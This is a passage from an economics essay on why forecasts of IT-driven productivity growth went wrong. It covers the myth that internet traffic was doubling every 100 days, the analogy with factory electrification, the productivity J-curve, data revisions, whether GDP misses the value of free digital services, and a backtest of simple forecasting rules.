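Odlyzko's estimate was less certain than this refutation, because most internet companies did not publish their traffic. He used "doubling" to mean growth of between 70% and 150% a year. But other evidence supported his estimate. Traffic on the Swiss academic network's link to the United States grew a steady 88% a year for almost five years, and growth hardly sped up when the network tripled the link's capacity. A study by J.P. Morgan and McKinsey, which drew partly on his work, also found growth of about 100% a year. One consulting firm estimated 200%, still far below the 700% to 1,500% that the popular claim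 implied.

In a message to NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko traced one version of the claim to a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998. The department attributed it to UUNET, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic, and cited a paper by another company, Inktomi, that credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET. In 2000 O'Dell told a Stanford conference that the capacity of UUNET's network was doubling every four months. A network's capacity, the amount of traffic it could carry, can grow much faster than the traffic people send. According to Odlyzko (2010), in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, UUNET's executives were mostly talking about capacity, and only their own network's.

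Jessica Yu (2010) disputed part of this account on the same list. Yu recalled that the statement did concern traffic, but only UUNET's, and that it was based on figures from a limited period. If so, the company had extrapolated too far from a short burst of growth. Yu thought it unfair to assume that anyone had meant to mislead. On either account, a statement about UUNET alone came to be treated as one about the whole internet.

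The error survived partly because it suited people who were selling network capacity. When discussing results for the third quarter of 2000, James Crowe, head of the fiber-optic company Level 3, cited the supposed doubling of traffic as proof that the supply of fiber could not meet demand. Odlyzko thought the claim had surely helped inflate the shares of companies that made optical networks. Capacity on the Swiss link was growing 165% a year, almost twice as fast as its traffic. The error also survived because good data were scarce. The government stopped running the main network and publishing its traffic in the mid-1990s, and CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, noted that there had been "no real data since 1995."

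The true growth rate, a doubling every year, was still far faster than the growth of telephone traffic, which was about 10% a year. Companies planning for the true rate would still have needed to build a great deal, but not all the cable that sat unused after 2001.

### Early forecasts and false ones

Any forecast of growth can be excused as right but early if the growth continues long enough, so a delay means more when compared with the forecast's own horizon. In 1999 Forrester forecast online sales five years ahead. Sales took seven years to reach the forecast level by Forrester's own count and twelve by the Census count. The forecast was useful to someone who wanted to know whether Americans would shop online, but someone who invested in an online shop because of its expected sales in 2004 needed enough money to last until 2006 or 2011.

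Odlyzko observed that new products and services on the internet still took about a decade to spread widely, except for the web and its browsers. The retail forecasts fit this pattern, since their main error was to expect a decade or more of growth within five years. The forecasts of online marketplaces were wrong about more than timing, because companies mostly kept buying electronically from suppliers they already knew. The 6% growth predicted in "The Long Boom" didn't arrive later either, and the claim about traffic was a false statement of fact.

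Even a perfect forecast of online sales would have been a poor guide to productivity. Total factor productivity in wholesale and retail trade grew quickly during the boom, when at most about 2% of retail sales were online. It barely grew from 2004 to 2023, while the online share rose past 15%.

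## Did it pay to assume a long lag?

Forecasters who extended recent trends could not foresee the boom, because productivity growth had been slow for two decades. Economic history gave a reason to expect one, since factories had taken about forty years to get much out of electricity and computers might take as long. People who reasoned this way expected computers to raise productivity when the trend-followers did not. But they could not predict the timing to within a decade, and after 2004 some of them hoped for a second boom that had not come by 2019.

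### How electricity changed factories

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, compared computers with electric power at the same age in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990). Edison and Swan produced usable light bulbs in 1879, and the first central power stations followed in 1881. Intel brought out a memory chip in 1969. Judging computers in 1990 was therefore much like judging electricity in 1900, when it had done almost nothing for productivity. David thought it was too early to call computers a disappointment.

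Electric motors were driving some factory machines by about 1883, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. The table, calculated from Atack and Bateman's horsepower figures in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, shows how slowly the motors' share of power capacity in US factories grew.

| Year | 1899 | 1904 | 1909 | 1914 | 1919 | 1925 | 1929 |
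|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors (%) | 5 | 12 | 25 | 39 | 55 | 73 | 82 |

Devine (1983) put the 1929 share slightly lower, at about 78%. The productivity gains came at the end of this period. David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that TFP in US manufacturing grew 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929.

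The delay had a lot to do with buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. Factories that switched to electricity often attached a motor to each section of shafting, so that it drove a group of machines. This "group drive" added new equipment to the old and left the layout unchanged.

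The larger gains came from "unit drive," in which every machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts to support, a factory could be a light, single-story building. Managers could arrange machines to follow the flow of materials, and change one department without shutting down the rest.

It rarely paid to tear down a working factory to get these benefits. A 1923 study of Japanese spinning mills, which David and Wright cite, found that unit drive equipment cost 10% to 27% more to install than group drive equipment, before counting any savings on a new building. So the change had to wait until companies built new plants, as many American companies did in the 1920s. Power from utilities had also become much cheaper after about 1914, and architects and engineers had learned from experience how to design the new factories.

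Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. David tied about half of the acceleration in manufacturing TFP growth to the spread of electric motors. David and Wright stressed that mass immigration from Europe ended after 1914, which helped raise real industrial wages to 50% to 70% above their level a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring and kept workers longer. No one in 1900 could have predicted the timing of these labor market changes by studying the technology.

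The lag was also shorter in other countries. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories relied on electric power about as much as American ones did. Japanese industry, using technology borrowed from abroad, already relied on it more than American industry did by 1930. Countries that start later can avoid the early mistakes, so the lag in one country is only a rough guide to the lag in another.

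### Turning the analogy into a date

David did not offer his comparison of the computer and the dynamo as a forecast. *Computer And Dynamo* (David, 1989), a longer version, urged readers to keep "an appropriately long time-frame in mind", but its summary gave no number of years, and David stressed that such transitions depend on events along the way. He and Wright later wrote that the resemblance did not mean computers must eventually cause a surge in productivity.

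Suppose a forecaster in the 1990s had ignored these warnings and taken the analogy literally. The forecaster could have counted the years from an early milestone for electricity to the surge in manufacturing productivity that began around 1919, then added that number to the date of the matching milestone for computers.

| Milestone for electricity | Years to 1919 | Milestone for computers | Payoff begins |
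|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb, 1879 | 40 | Intel's memory chip, 1969 | 2009 |
| Motors reach 5% of factory power, 1899 | 20 | Computers reach 5% of equipment services, 1985 | 2005 |
| First power stations, 1881 | 38 | First commercial US computer, 1951 | 1989 |

Equipment services are the work companies get from their machinery in a year. David and Wright cite estimates that computers supplied about 0.6% of these services in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 18.4% in 1992.

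The boom began around 1995 and was over by 2005. David's own pairing of the light bulb with the memory chip puts its start fourteen years too late, when productivity growth had already fallen back. Pairing the first power stations with the first commercial computers puts it six years too early. A forecaster can't tell from the history of electricity which pairing to use, and the choice changes the predicted date by twenty years.

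The electrification analogy also offered some evidence about how long a boom lasts. TFP growth in US manufacturing fell from 5.3% a year in the 1920s to just under 2% from 1929 to 1937. In Japan it rose to 4.3% in the 1920s and then fell back to 2.2%, its rate before the surge. The Depression makes these figures hard to interpret, and David and Wright saw the 1920s as the start of an era of fast growth that lasted into the 1970s. Even so, a forecaster in 2004 who remembered the 1920s had some reason to doubt that a nine-year boom would run for another ten. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) says he thinks the electrification story helped economists predict IT's delayed payoff, but he wants people to give equal weight to how early that payoff petered out.

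### Investment that the statistics miss

David described why the gains came late. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) later modeled how the same process distorts the productivity figures. They started from the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. To use it well, companies must also invest in training, new procedures and reorganization. Official statistics leave out much of this investment, which economists call intangible.

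A hypothetical company with 100 workers sells $10 million of goods a year. One year it takes ten of them off their usual jobs to build an online ordering system, rewrite its procedures and teach customers to use the web. That work costs $1 million, and the statistics don't count the result as output. The system then lets the company produce an extra $250,000 a year for five years with the same staff and equipment, a return of about 8% a year on the $1 million.

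| | Before | Year of building | Each of the next 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Counted output ($ million) | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.25 |
| Uncounted investment ($ million) | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Measured TFP (before = 100) | 100 | 90 | 102.5 |
| True TFP (before = 100) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the year it builds the ordering system, the company looks 10% less productive, although its workers produce as much as ever if we count the system itself. Afterward it looks 2.5% more productive than before the project. The extra output is a return on the system, but the system is missing from the capital figures, so the gain shows up as TFP. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, a bit like the letter J.

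For a whole economy, what matters is how fast uncounted investment and the stock of uncounted capital are growing:

error in measured TFP growth = c × g(uncounted capital) − i × g(uncounted investment)

Here c and i are the income from uncounted capital and the amount of uncounted investment, each as a share of output. Suppose both are 4%. Early on, uncounted investment might grow 20% a year and the stock of uncounted capital 10%. The error in measured TFP growth is then 0.04 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = −0.4 percentage points, so measured growth is too low. If investment growth later slows to 2% while the stock is still growing 10%, measured TFP growth is about 0.3 points too high. If both grow at the same rate, there is no error. This is why Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found almost no distortion from research and development, where uncounted investment is large but has grown steadily.

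Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used share prices to estimate how much investment the statistics miss. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of its unrecorded ones. An earlier study co-written by Brynjolfsson found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with as much as $12 of market value. In the published version of their J-curve paper (2021), the three economists concluded that counting the intangibles linked to computer hardware and software would raise the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure.

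That big correction depends on an uncertain estimate. The $12 figure had a standard error of about $4, so the true value could easily have been $5 or $20. The 2018 draft assumed $10 of market value for each dollar of software or hardware, which implies $9 of hidden investment. At $5, there would be only $4 of hidden investment, less than half as much. Share prices can also be too high or reflect a company's market power.

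The correction doesn't explain the slowdown after 2004 either. In the draft, official TFP growth fell by 1.23 percentage points between 1995–2004 and 2005–17, while corrected growth fell by 1.68 points, because the correction raised growth more in the boom years than in the later period. It also explains little of the paradox that started the debate, because the gap between official and corrected figures became noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark about computers.

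### How long was the lag?

If companies need time to learn how to use computers, the gains should show up some years after the spending. In *Information and Communications Technology as a General-Purpose Technology*, Susanto Basu and John Fernald (2007) looked for this pattern in US industries. TFP accelerated more after 2000 in industries whose IT capital had grown quickly in the 1990s. Among industries with similar past spending, those that were adding IT fastest in the 2000s had smaller accelerations. Both results fit the J-curve, in which IT spending diverts effort at first and raises productivity later.

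Barry Bosworth of the Brookings Institution and Jack Triplett found such links fragile. Caution is warranted because the data cover a few dozen industries and a single boom. The industries that spent most on IT in the 1990s may also have cut costs hardest after the crash, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

Data on individual companies are more convincing because there are more data points. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Computers contributed about as much to output as their cost would suggest when measured over one year, but up to five times as much when measured over five to seven years. Companies that buy more computers may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers, but the growth of the effect over time fits a lag.

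The equipment spread faster than the productivity gains did. Greenstein found in *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?* that between 1968 and 1983 the average mainframe in use was never more than six or seven years behind the best available. This supports David's view that reorganizing work takes longer than installing machines.

These studies suggest that IT spending paid off after about five to ten years, much sooner than the forty years in the dynamo story. US spending on IT peaked as a share of GDP in 2000, so a lag of that length implies that the delayed gains would fade between about 2005 and 2010. Productivity growth did slow in 2005 and 2006. A forecaster who took the company-level lag seriously in 2004 would have had a better reason for caution than the SPF panel's running average. This is partly hindsight, though, since Basu and Fernald published their results only in 2007.

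### Waiting for a second wave

At the end of their paper, David and Wright named specialized handheld devices, electronic ordering and invoicing between companies, and working from home as the best prospects for a sustained, "yeast-like" surge in productivity in the early twenty-first century. The metaphor came from the economist Arnold Harberger, who distinguished growth that raises most industries together, like yeast in dough, from growth that appears in scattered places, like mushrooms. Productivity growth in the 1920s fit the yeast pattern, speeding up in 13 of the 14 main branches of US manufacturing.

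Their technological forecast was good, as handheld devices, electronic invoices and remote work all became common. Their economic forecast looked good for a few years, since productivity grew very fast from 2001 to 2004. But productivity growth then averaged 1.5% a year until 2019, and TFP growth slowed in about two-thirds of industries. The surge was neither sustained nor spread evenly across industries. They had hedged by writing of prospects and giving no growth rate, so we can fairly conclude only that the prospect they found most promising did not materialize for at least fifteen years.

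David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel made a more exact forecast in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013). They answered no, with a baseline forecast for labor productivity growth of about 1.75% a year. Because computer chips were still improving quickly, they also saw a reasonable prospect that growth would return to its long-run average of about 2.25% or go higher, but they set no deadline. This had not happened by 2019. Growth has averaged 2.2% since then, which brings the average since 2013 to roughly 1.8%, close to their baseline.

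Some economists soon had the same hope for AI. In 2017 CBO cut its ten-year forecast of productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 1.5%. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson objected in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unpacking the AI-Productivity Paradox*. They argued that the recent slowdown did not help predict future growth and was no reason to lower expectations, because earlier general-purpose technologies had needed "years or even decades" of complementary inventions before they raised productivity.

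So far they have been right about CBO's forecast. If growth from 2017 to 2019 was close to its 1.5% average for 2007–19, productivity has grown about 2% a year since the cut, and CBO's old number was closer than its new one. Whether AI contributed is a separate question. They also gave no number or date, so a payoff in either 2019 or 2040 would have fit their argument.

Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk at an Australian workshop, reported that productivity growth had slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries and that the slowdown had lasted more than fifteen years. He contrasted this with rapid progress in image recognition and protein folding, and the J-curve offered a way to reconcile the two. This kind of argument can last a long time, because each further year of slow growth could count as another year of the lag.

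### What a lag claim has to specify

A claim that a technology will pay off eventually fits any data, because slow growth can always be explained by saying the payoff hasn't arrived yet. To learn anything from the outcome, a forecaster has to say how likely the payoff is at different dates.

Suppose that in 2004 a forecaster put the chance of a second IT boom at 60%, spread evenly over the next thirty years, and the chance that it would never come at 40%. Fifteen years later there has been no boom. That rules out half of the 60%, leaving 30% against 40% for "never," so the chance that a boom will ever come has fallen to 30/70, or 43%. But the chance that it will start within the next ten years has risen from 20% to 29%, because fewer possible start dates remain. Someone who only advises patience never has to make this calculation, which shows that a forecaster can reasonably become more doubtful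 about the boom while also thinking it more likely to start soon.

The starting point of a lag matters as much as its length. A lag of twenty-five years from the invention of the memory chip and a lag of seven years from a company's purchase of computers can both be correct, because they measure different things. A forecaster also needs to say how large the gain will be and how long it will last. The boom of 1995–2004 surprised people both when it began and when it ended, and a forecast of the lag before it began would not have helped them predict its end.

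It also helps to name something that should happen before productivity rises. For electricity, this was the spread of factories built for unit drive. If new plants had still been built with shafts and belts throughout the 1920s, forecasters who expected electricity to raise productivity could have postponed their predicted date without waiting years for the productivity figures. For computers, it might have been the number of companies that had redesigned their purchasing or supply chains, which is harder to count than the number that owned computers.

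Brynjolfsson's bet with Gordon, which runs to the end of 2029, meets some of these requirements. He is ahead, with productivity growth averaging 2.2% since 2019 against the 1.8% he needs. But the bet doesn't test what caused the growth, so he could win because of a pandemic-era reshuffling of jobs and businesses, or lose even if AI's productivity gains are a few years away.

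## Did the statistics miss the internet's gains?

Some economists who saw little payoff from computers in the official figures decided that the figures were wrong. Some expected revisions to the data to show more growth, and they were right about the mid-1990s. Others thought that GDP leaves out much of what the internet gives people, and that no ordinary revision would add it. GDP does leave out a lot, but not nearly enough to explain why growth slowed after 2004.

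### How 0.8% became 2.7%

In February 1997 the official figures put average productivity growth over the previous ten years at 0.7%, according to Kishor. The first estimate for 1996 alone was 0.8%. That estimate was later raised to 2.7%, which Kishor attributes to new data on hours worked, the decision to count software as investment, and the rest of the 1999 overhaul of the national accounts.

Revisions changed both the level and the direction of the productivity trend. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) compares the first and revised figures for productivity growth over four quarters, and the FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) does the same for average growth over 1989–95.

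| Period | Early figure | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–95 average | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Four quarters to the third quarter of 1995 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Four quarters to the third quarter of 1996 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 1996 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

Anyone reading the early figures in late 1996 saw productivity growth collapsing, when it was in fact speeding up.

Before 1999, GDP excluded the software an insurer bought because statisticians treated it much like electricity, as a cost used up in producing insurance. They then began counting software as investment, like a delivery truck, which made it part of GDP. Software spending was growing much faster than the rest of the economy, so including it raised the growth rate. If software is 1.5% of output and grows 15% a year while everything else grows 3%, counting it adds 0.015 × (15 − 3), or about 0.2 percentage points, to the growth rate.

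The overhaul also raised measured growth in earlier years, so it can't account for the whole boom. But it raised the 1996 figure by 1.9 points and the 1989–95 average by only 0.6, so the better data showed an acceleration that was missing from the first figures.

Revisions can lower growth estimates as well as raise them. The first estimate of growth in the year to the third quarter of 1995 was more than twice the revised one, and later revisions also reduced the very fast growth first reported for 2001–04. A forecaster who knows only that the data are unreliable has reason to be less certain but not to forecast a higher number, whereas Greenspan also had evidence about the direction of the error.

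### Greenspan's evidence

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which Greenspan chaired, sets US interest rates. When productivity grows faster, pay can rise without pushing up prices as much, as Krugman's failed inflation forecast showed, so the committee has less reason to raise rates.

Anderson and Kliesen (2011), in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*, traced Greenspan's views on productivity through the transcripts of the committee's meetings. In December 1992 he suggested that companies had got little from their computers because they lacked good software, and that this might be changing. By December 1995 he was telling the committee that "the data are lousy", though he expected to wait five to ten years to learn whether he was right about the technology.

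His first suspicions came too early, since even the revised figures put growth over 1989–95 at 1.5% a year, no faster than in the previous two decades. The Fed economist David Stockton had warned in August 1992 that a recovery was a bad time to judge the trend, because many people had overestimated it after the recession of the early 1980s and then been disappointed.

In 1996 Greenspan asked two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman, to examine the productivity figures sector by sector. They found that output per hour in nonfinancial corporations had grown about 1.75% a year since 1973. These companies produced about two-thirds of private business output, so they accounted for 1.2 percentage points of the 1.25% annual growth reported for private business. Output per hour in the rest of private business had apparently hardly grown in more than twenty years.

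Some results for single industries were even stranger. Measured output per hour in legal services fell 2.8% a year from 1977 to 1994, which would mean that an hour of legal work produced almost 40% less in 1994 than in 1977. Firms whose productivity fell that much should have lost money or closed, yet the owners of unincorporated businesses, many of them in services, maintained their share of income.

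Corrado and Slifman thought the price data were most likely at fault. Statisticians usually estimate a service industry's output by dividing its revenue by a price index. Suppose a law firm's billings rise 5% and its lawyers work 2% more hours. If the index shows fees rising 5%, measured output is flat and measured output per hour falls about 2%. If fees for comparable work really rose only 3%, output grew 2% and output per hour held steady. Corrado and Slifman calculated that if productivity had been flat in the service industries where it was measured as falling, productivity growth in the whole economy would have been nearly half a point a year faster.

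This was good evidence that the official figures were too low, but weak evidence of a boom, because the services problem went back to the 1970s and correcting it would have raised growth in the slow years too.

Better evidence of something new came from wages, prices and profits, which did not depend on the doubtful estimates of service output. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee Meeting of September 24, 1996* (1996) record that pay was rising faster than the year before, while inflation excluding food and energy had edged down and profit margins were high. If productivity growth had really slowed to 0.4%, faster pay growth should have pushed up prices or squeezed profits, but neither had happened. Companies were also reporting large gains from restructuring and new equipment. This evidence wasn't conclusive, because benefit costs were growing slowly and competition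 was making it hard for companies to raise prices.

Research on individual companies supported the same conclusion. By 1993 Brynjolfsson and Hitt had estimated that a dollar of computer capital in large firms returned about 81 cents a year, or nearly 50 cents after depreciation. Anderson and Kliesen found that the committee rarely discussed such academic papers.

### What he did with interest rates

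Unemployment had fallen to 5.1% by August 1996, and a substantial minority of the Fed's rate-setting committee wanted to raise rates. At the September meeting the committee voted 11 to 1 to keep its main policy rate at 5.25%. Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed dissented, arguing that tight labor markets had eventually brought higher inflation in the past. According to the minutes, the reported fall in the productivity of unincorporated businesses was "implausible", and true productivity growth was probably higher than reported.

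The committee had other reasons to wait besides productivity. The economy seemed to be slowing, and members expected any rise in inflation to be small and gradual, so a mistake would be easy to correct. They also said they would be more willing to raise rates than to cut them before the next meeting.

Inflation excluding food and energy kept drifting down through 1997, while unemployment fell to 4.7%. Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice chairman until 1996, had thought Greenspan was wrong, but he told Fortune (2026) that Greenspan "saw a genuine phenomenon before it was visible in the data." Rivlin, who voted with Greenspan in September 1996, later credited his "hunches and hopes" for rather good monetary policy.

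The policy was less daring than people now remember. The committee did not cut rates as inflation fell, so the inflation-adjusted rate rose to about 3% in 1997, roughly its level during the tightening of 1994–95. The committee also raised the rate by a quarter of a point in March 1997. Greenspan only had to be right that growth was faster than reported, whereas a ten-year forecaster must also say how fast it is and how long it will last.

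### What people would accept to give up Facebook

After 2004 the official productivity figures were disappointing again, and several economists, including Martin Feldstein and Joel Mokyr, argued that the figures understated progress. This time many of the supposedly missing gains came from free services. Someone who uses an online map instead of buying an atlas may be better off, but the money spent on atlases disappears from GDP and little replaces it.

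Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) measured the value of such services with online choice experiments. Each participant chose between keeping a service and giving it up for a set period in return for a stated payment. The payment varied between people, so the share who accepted each amount gave a demand curve. To encourage honest answers about Facebook, the researchers carried out a random selection of the choices and paid those people to stay off it for a month. The median user wanted about $48 for the month in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

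They also asked people about whole categories of service, without making real payments. The median person wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps.

These sums are large partly because participants said how much they would accept to give up each service, which can be far more than they could pay. The total for the three services is almost $30,000 a year, about 70% of average after-tax income per person at the time. People would also want a lot of money to give up running water or electricity, but GDP includes only what they pay for them. The experiments show convincingly that free services are valuable, but a large value today does not mean that the value has been growing faster than it used to.

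### The arithmetic of the missing output

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, worked out how large the uncounted gains would have to be. Nonfarm business productivity grew 0.711% a quarter from 1995 to 2004 and 0.330% a quarter from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. If growth had not slowed, it would have been 0.381 points higher in each of those 43 quarters:

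1.00381^43 ≈ 1.178

Output would therefore have been 17.8% higher by 2015. With GDP at $18.06 trillion, that is an extra $3.2 trillion a year. But the nonfarm business figures leave out about a quarter of GDP, so Syverson repeated the calculation with productivity for the whole economy, which slowed a little less. He got $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 for every American. For mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown, the average person in 2015 had to be getting $8,400 a year more in uncounted benefits than in 2004.

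Facebook is a useful test because it launched in 2004, so nearly all of its value is new since then. At $48 a month, the median user would want $576 a year to give it up, about 7% of the missing amount. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, writing with Erwin Diewert and Kevin Fox, estimated that counting Facebook's benefits would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth, which is less than a tenth of the slowdown.

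Most other online services also require internet access, so what people will pay for a connection reflects part of what those services are worth. Syverson updated five estimates of the internet's consumer surplus to 2015. The last column below spreads each amount over the years since 2004, as a share of GDP. For the first four rows, that share is an upper limit because some of the surplus already existed in 2004.

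| How researchers estimated the surplus | Surplus in 2015 ($ billion) | Share of $2.7 trillion | Added growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from homes that switched from dial-up to broadband | 17–26 | 1% or less | 0.01 |
| Homes' demand for broadband, first study | 54–73 | 2–3% | 0.04 |
| Homes' demand for broadband, second study | 96 | 4% | 0.05 |
| Detailed records of broadband purchases | up to 132 | 5% | 0.07 |
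| Value of the time people spend online | 842 | 31% | 0.4 |

The last estimate is much larger because it counts time as well as money. It uses a 2006 method developed by Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow, who reasoned that people who spend hours on something must value it even if it costs them little. Syverson treated as leisure all 10.8 hours a day that the average person did not spend on work, sleep or personal care, and valued each hour at the average after-tax wage of $21.90. Adding the value of this time to income gave $128,400 per person. Goolsbee and Klenow's highest estimate put the internet's surplus at 3% of that, or about $3,850 for each person with broadband. Syverson then subtracted the equivalent sum for 2004, when far fewer people had broadband.

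Even this generous estimate explains less than a third of the missing output. The true share is probably smaller, because GDP also missed large gains during the boom, when many American households first went online between 1995 and 2004.

Syverson also compared countries. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 rich countries, all except Spain, and the average fell from 2.58% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.38% in 2005–14. If uncounted digital services were the cause, growth should have slowed most where people used the internet most, but he found no such relationship. This test is weaker than his dollar estimates because it covers only 25 countries, measures internet use only by the share of homes with broadband, and has a wide margin of error. It might not have detected a slowdown that was half a percentage point larger in a country with broadband in 30 percentage points more of its homes.

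His test of the technology industries is harder to dispute. The output of computer makers, the information sector and computer services grew 64% in real terms from 2004 to 2015. It would have had to grow almost fivefold to account for the missing $2.7 trillion.

### Was the error getting worse?

Byrne and colleagues corrected the official figures for the errors they could estimate. They found serious errors, especially in the prices of computers and communications equipment, but correcting them made the slowdown in labor productivity slightly larger.

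The effect of a price error on measured growth depends on how much of the product a country makes. Suppose computers are 2% of US output and official figures understate their annual improvement by 5 percentage points. Measured national growth is then 0.10 points too low. If the error grows to 8 points but computers shrink to 0.5% of output, growth is only 0.04 points too low. American production of IT hardware fell sharply after 2004, so even larger errors lowered measured growth by less.

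Statisticians were also slow to count new products during the boom. They added video recorders and cell phones to the consumer price index about a decade after the products appeared, when their prices had already dropped by around 80%.

Byrne and colleagues estimated that better internet access and online shopping would add only about 0.05 percentage points more to annual growth after 2004 than before. They treated most of what people get from Facebook or Google as something consumers produce for themselves in their free time, like an evening of television. On this view, a better social network makes leisure more valuable without making businesses more productive. Leaving out those gains is right for a forecast of output per hour at work, though it may seem too narrow to a reader who cares about living standards.

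Productivity growth also slowed in industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, including shops, utilities and factories that make things other than computers, and free apps can't explain the slowdown there.

### When doubting the figures helps a forecaster

Forecasters need to know whether statisticians will eventually correct an error. A forecaster who noticed in 1996 that GDP left out software could expect a revision, which came three years later. Official GDP still leaves out the consumer surplus from Facebook, so a forecaster who accepts the choice experiments' estimates of that surplus may still have no reason to raise a forecast of official productivity.

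The other evidence also differed, except that profits were unusually high in both periods. In 1996 pay was accelerating while inflation was not, which is hard to explain without faster productivity growth. Syverson found that after 2004 the growth in national income came from profits while labor income fell, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were paying more and more people to make things they gave away.

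Measurement error would also have to be much larger than estimated to explain why productivity growth after 2004 fell short of forecasts. Long-run projections made in 2006 and 2007 averaged 2.3% a year, 0.8 points above the growth that followed. Four of Syverson's five estimates would close less than a tenth of that gap, and the largest would close about half. Years of revisions have not closed it either, and BLS still puts growth over 2004–19 at 1.5%.

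Even in the 1990s, distrusting the published figures would only have partly corrected a forecast. A forecaster in early 1997 who added Corrado and Slifman's half point to the published ten-year average of 0.7% would have predicted 1.2%, the same as CBO, and been just as far off. To do better, the forecaster would also have had to believe, as Greenspan did, that companies were getting more out of their computers than before.

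## Which forecasting rules would have come closest?

A forecaster who ignored computers and predicted that productivity would grow at its long-run average would have done about as well as the professionals. Following the recent trend would have done worse. These results come from a small backtest of seven rules at three dates, using, with a few exceptions, only figures available at the time. The best rules differed only slightly in accuracy, and each of the seven missed by more than half a percentage point on average.

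### Seven rules at three dates

The three dates are early 1997, when the boom had begun but the statistics did not yet show it; early 2001, near its middle; and early 2007, after it had ended. Each forecast is for average growth in nonfarm business output per hour over the next ten years.

Two of the rules copy a published forecast, either CBO's projection or the SPF median. The other five are averages that anyone could have calculated from published figures. Growth rates in the table are in percent a year, and errors are in percentage points. An asterisk marks a growth rate calculated or estimated for this comparison. The errors are calculated too.

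| Rule | 1997 forecast | Error | 2001 forecast | Error | 2007 forecast | Error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SPF median | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.1* | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average of last ten years | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.2* | 0.3 | 2.7* | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average of last five years | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.9* | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Long-run average | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
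| Half ten-year, half long-run | 1.1* | 1.6 | 2.2* | 0.3 | 2.5* | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Return to the 1973–95 rate | 0.9* | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| **Growth that followed** | **2.7** | | **2.5*** | | **1.5** | | |

Most of the 1997 inputs come from the Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic and Budget Outlook* (1997). Its long-run average starts in 1960, and the "five-year" average is its figure for the six years from 1990 to 1996. The 1973–95 rate combines its averages for three shorter periods ending in 1996. The ten-year average is the 0.7% that Kishor says BLS was reporting that February. Kishor also puts the SPF forecast at 1.5%, but Edge and colleagues recorded a dip to 1.3% that winter. Using 1.3% would raise the panel's error for 1997 to 1.4 points and its average error to 0.7.

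In January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that productivity had grown 1.5% a year in 1974–95 and 2.9% a year since then. The ten-year average for 2001 assumes five years at each rate. The long-run averages for 2001 and 2007 start in 1951 and 1950, respectively. Both are CBO's estimates of the trend with the business cycle removed.

The recent averages for 2007 come from today's figures, which breaks the rule about using only contemporary data. In its January 2007 report, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the 2002–06 trend at only 2.0%. A forecaster who used that estimate would have been 0.5 points too high instead of 1.4. The SPF figure for 2007 is a linear interpolation between the panel's 2.5% in 2004 and its 2.0% in 2008, so it could be off by a few tenths of a point.

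The outcomes are also approximate. Kishor's figures for growth in the decades after the 1992–98 forecasts go up to 2.7%, and BLS's annual rates give slightly more for 1997–2006. Growth in 2001–10 was between about 2.3% and 2.7%, depending on the rate assumed for the last four years, and the table uses the midpoint. The outcome for 2007 is the average for 2007–19. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points in the table therefore mean little, and the SPF panel's perfect score in 2001 is partly due to rounding.

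The long-run average tied with the SPF median for the smallest error in 1997 and had one of the smaller errors in 2007. It could have done better in 1997 with a longer history. On the figures available at the time, productivity grew 2.5% a year from 1960 to 1973. If it had also grown at that rate from 1948 to 1960, the average since 1948 would have been about 1.8%, and the error 0.9 points. On today's revised figures, the average for 1948–96 is about 2.3%, which would have been 0.4 points too low.

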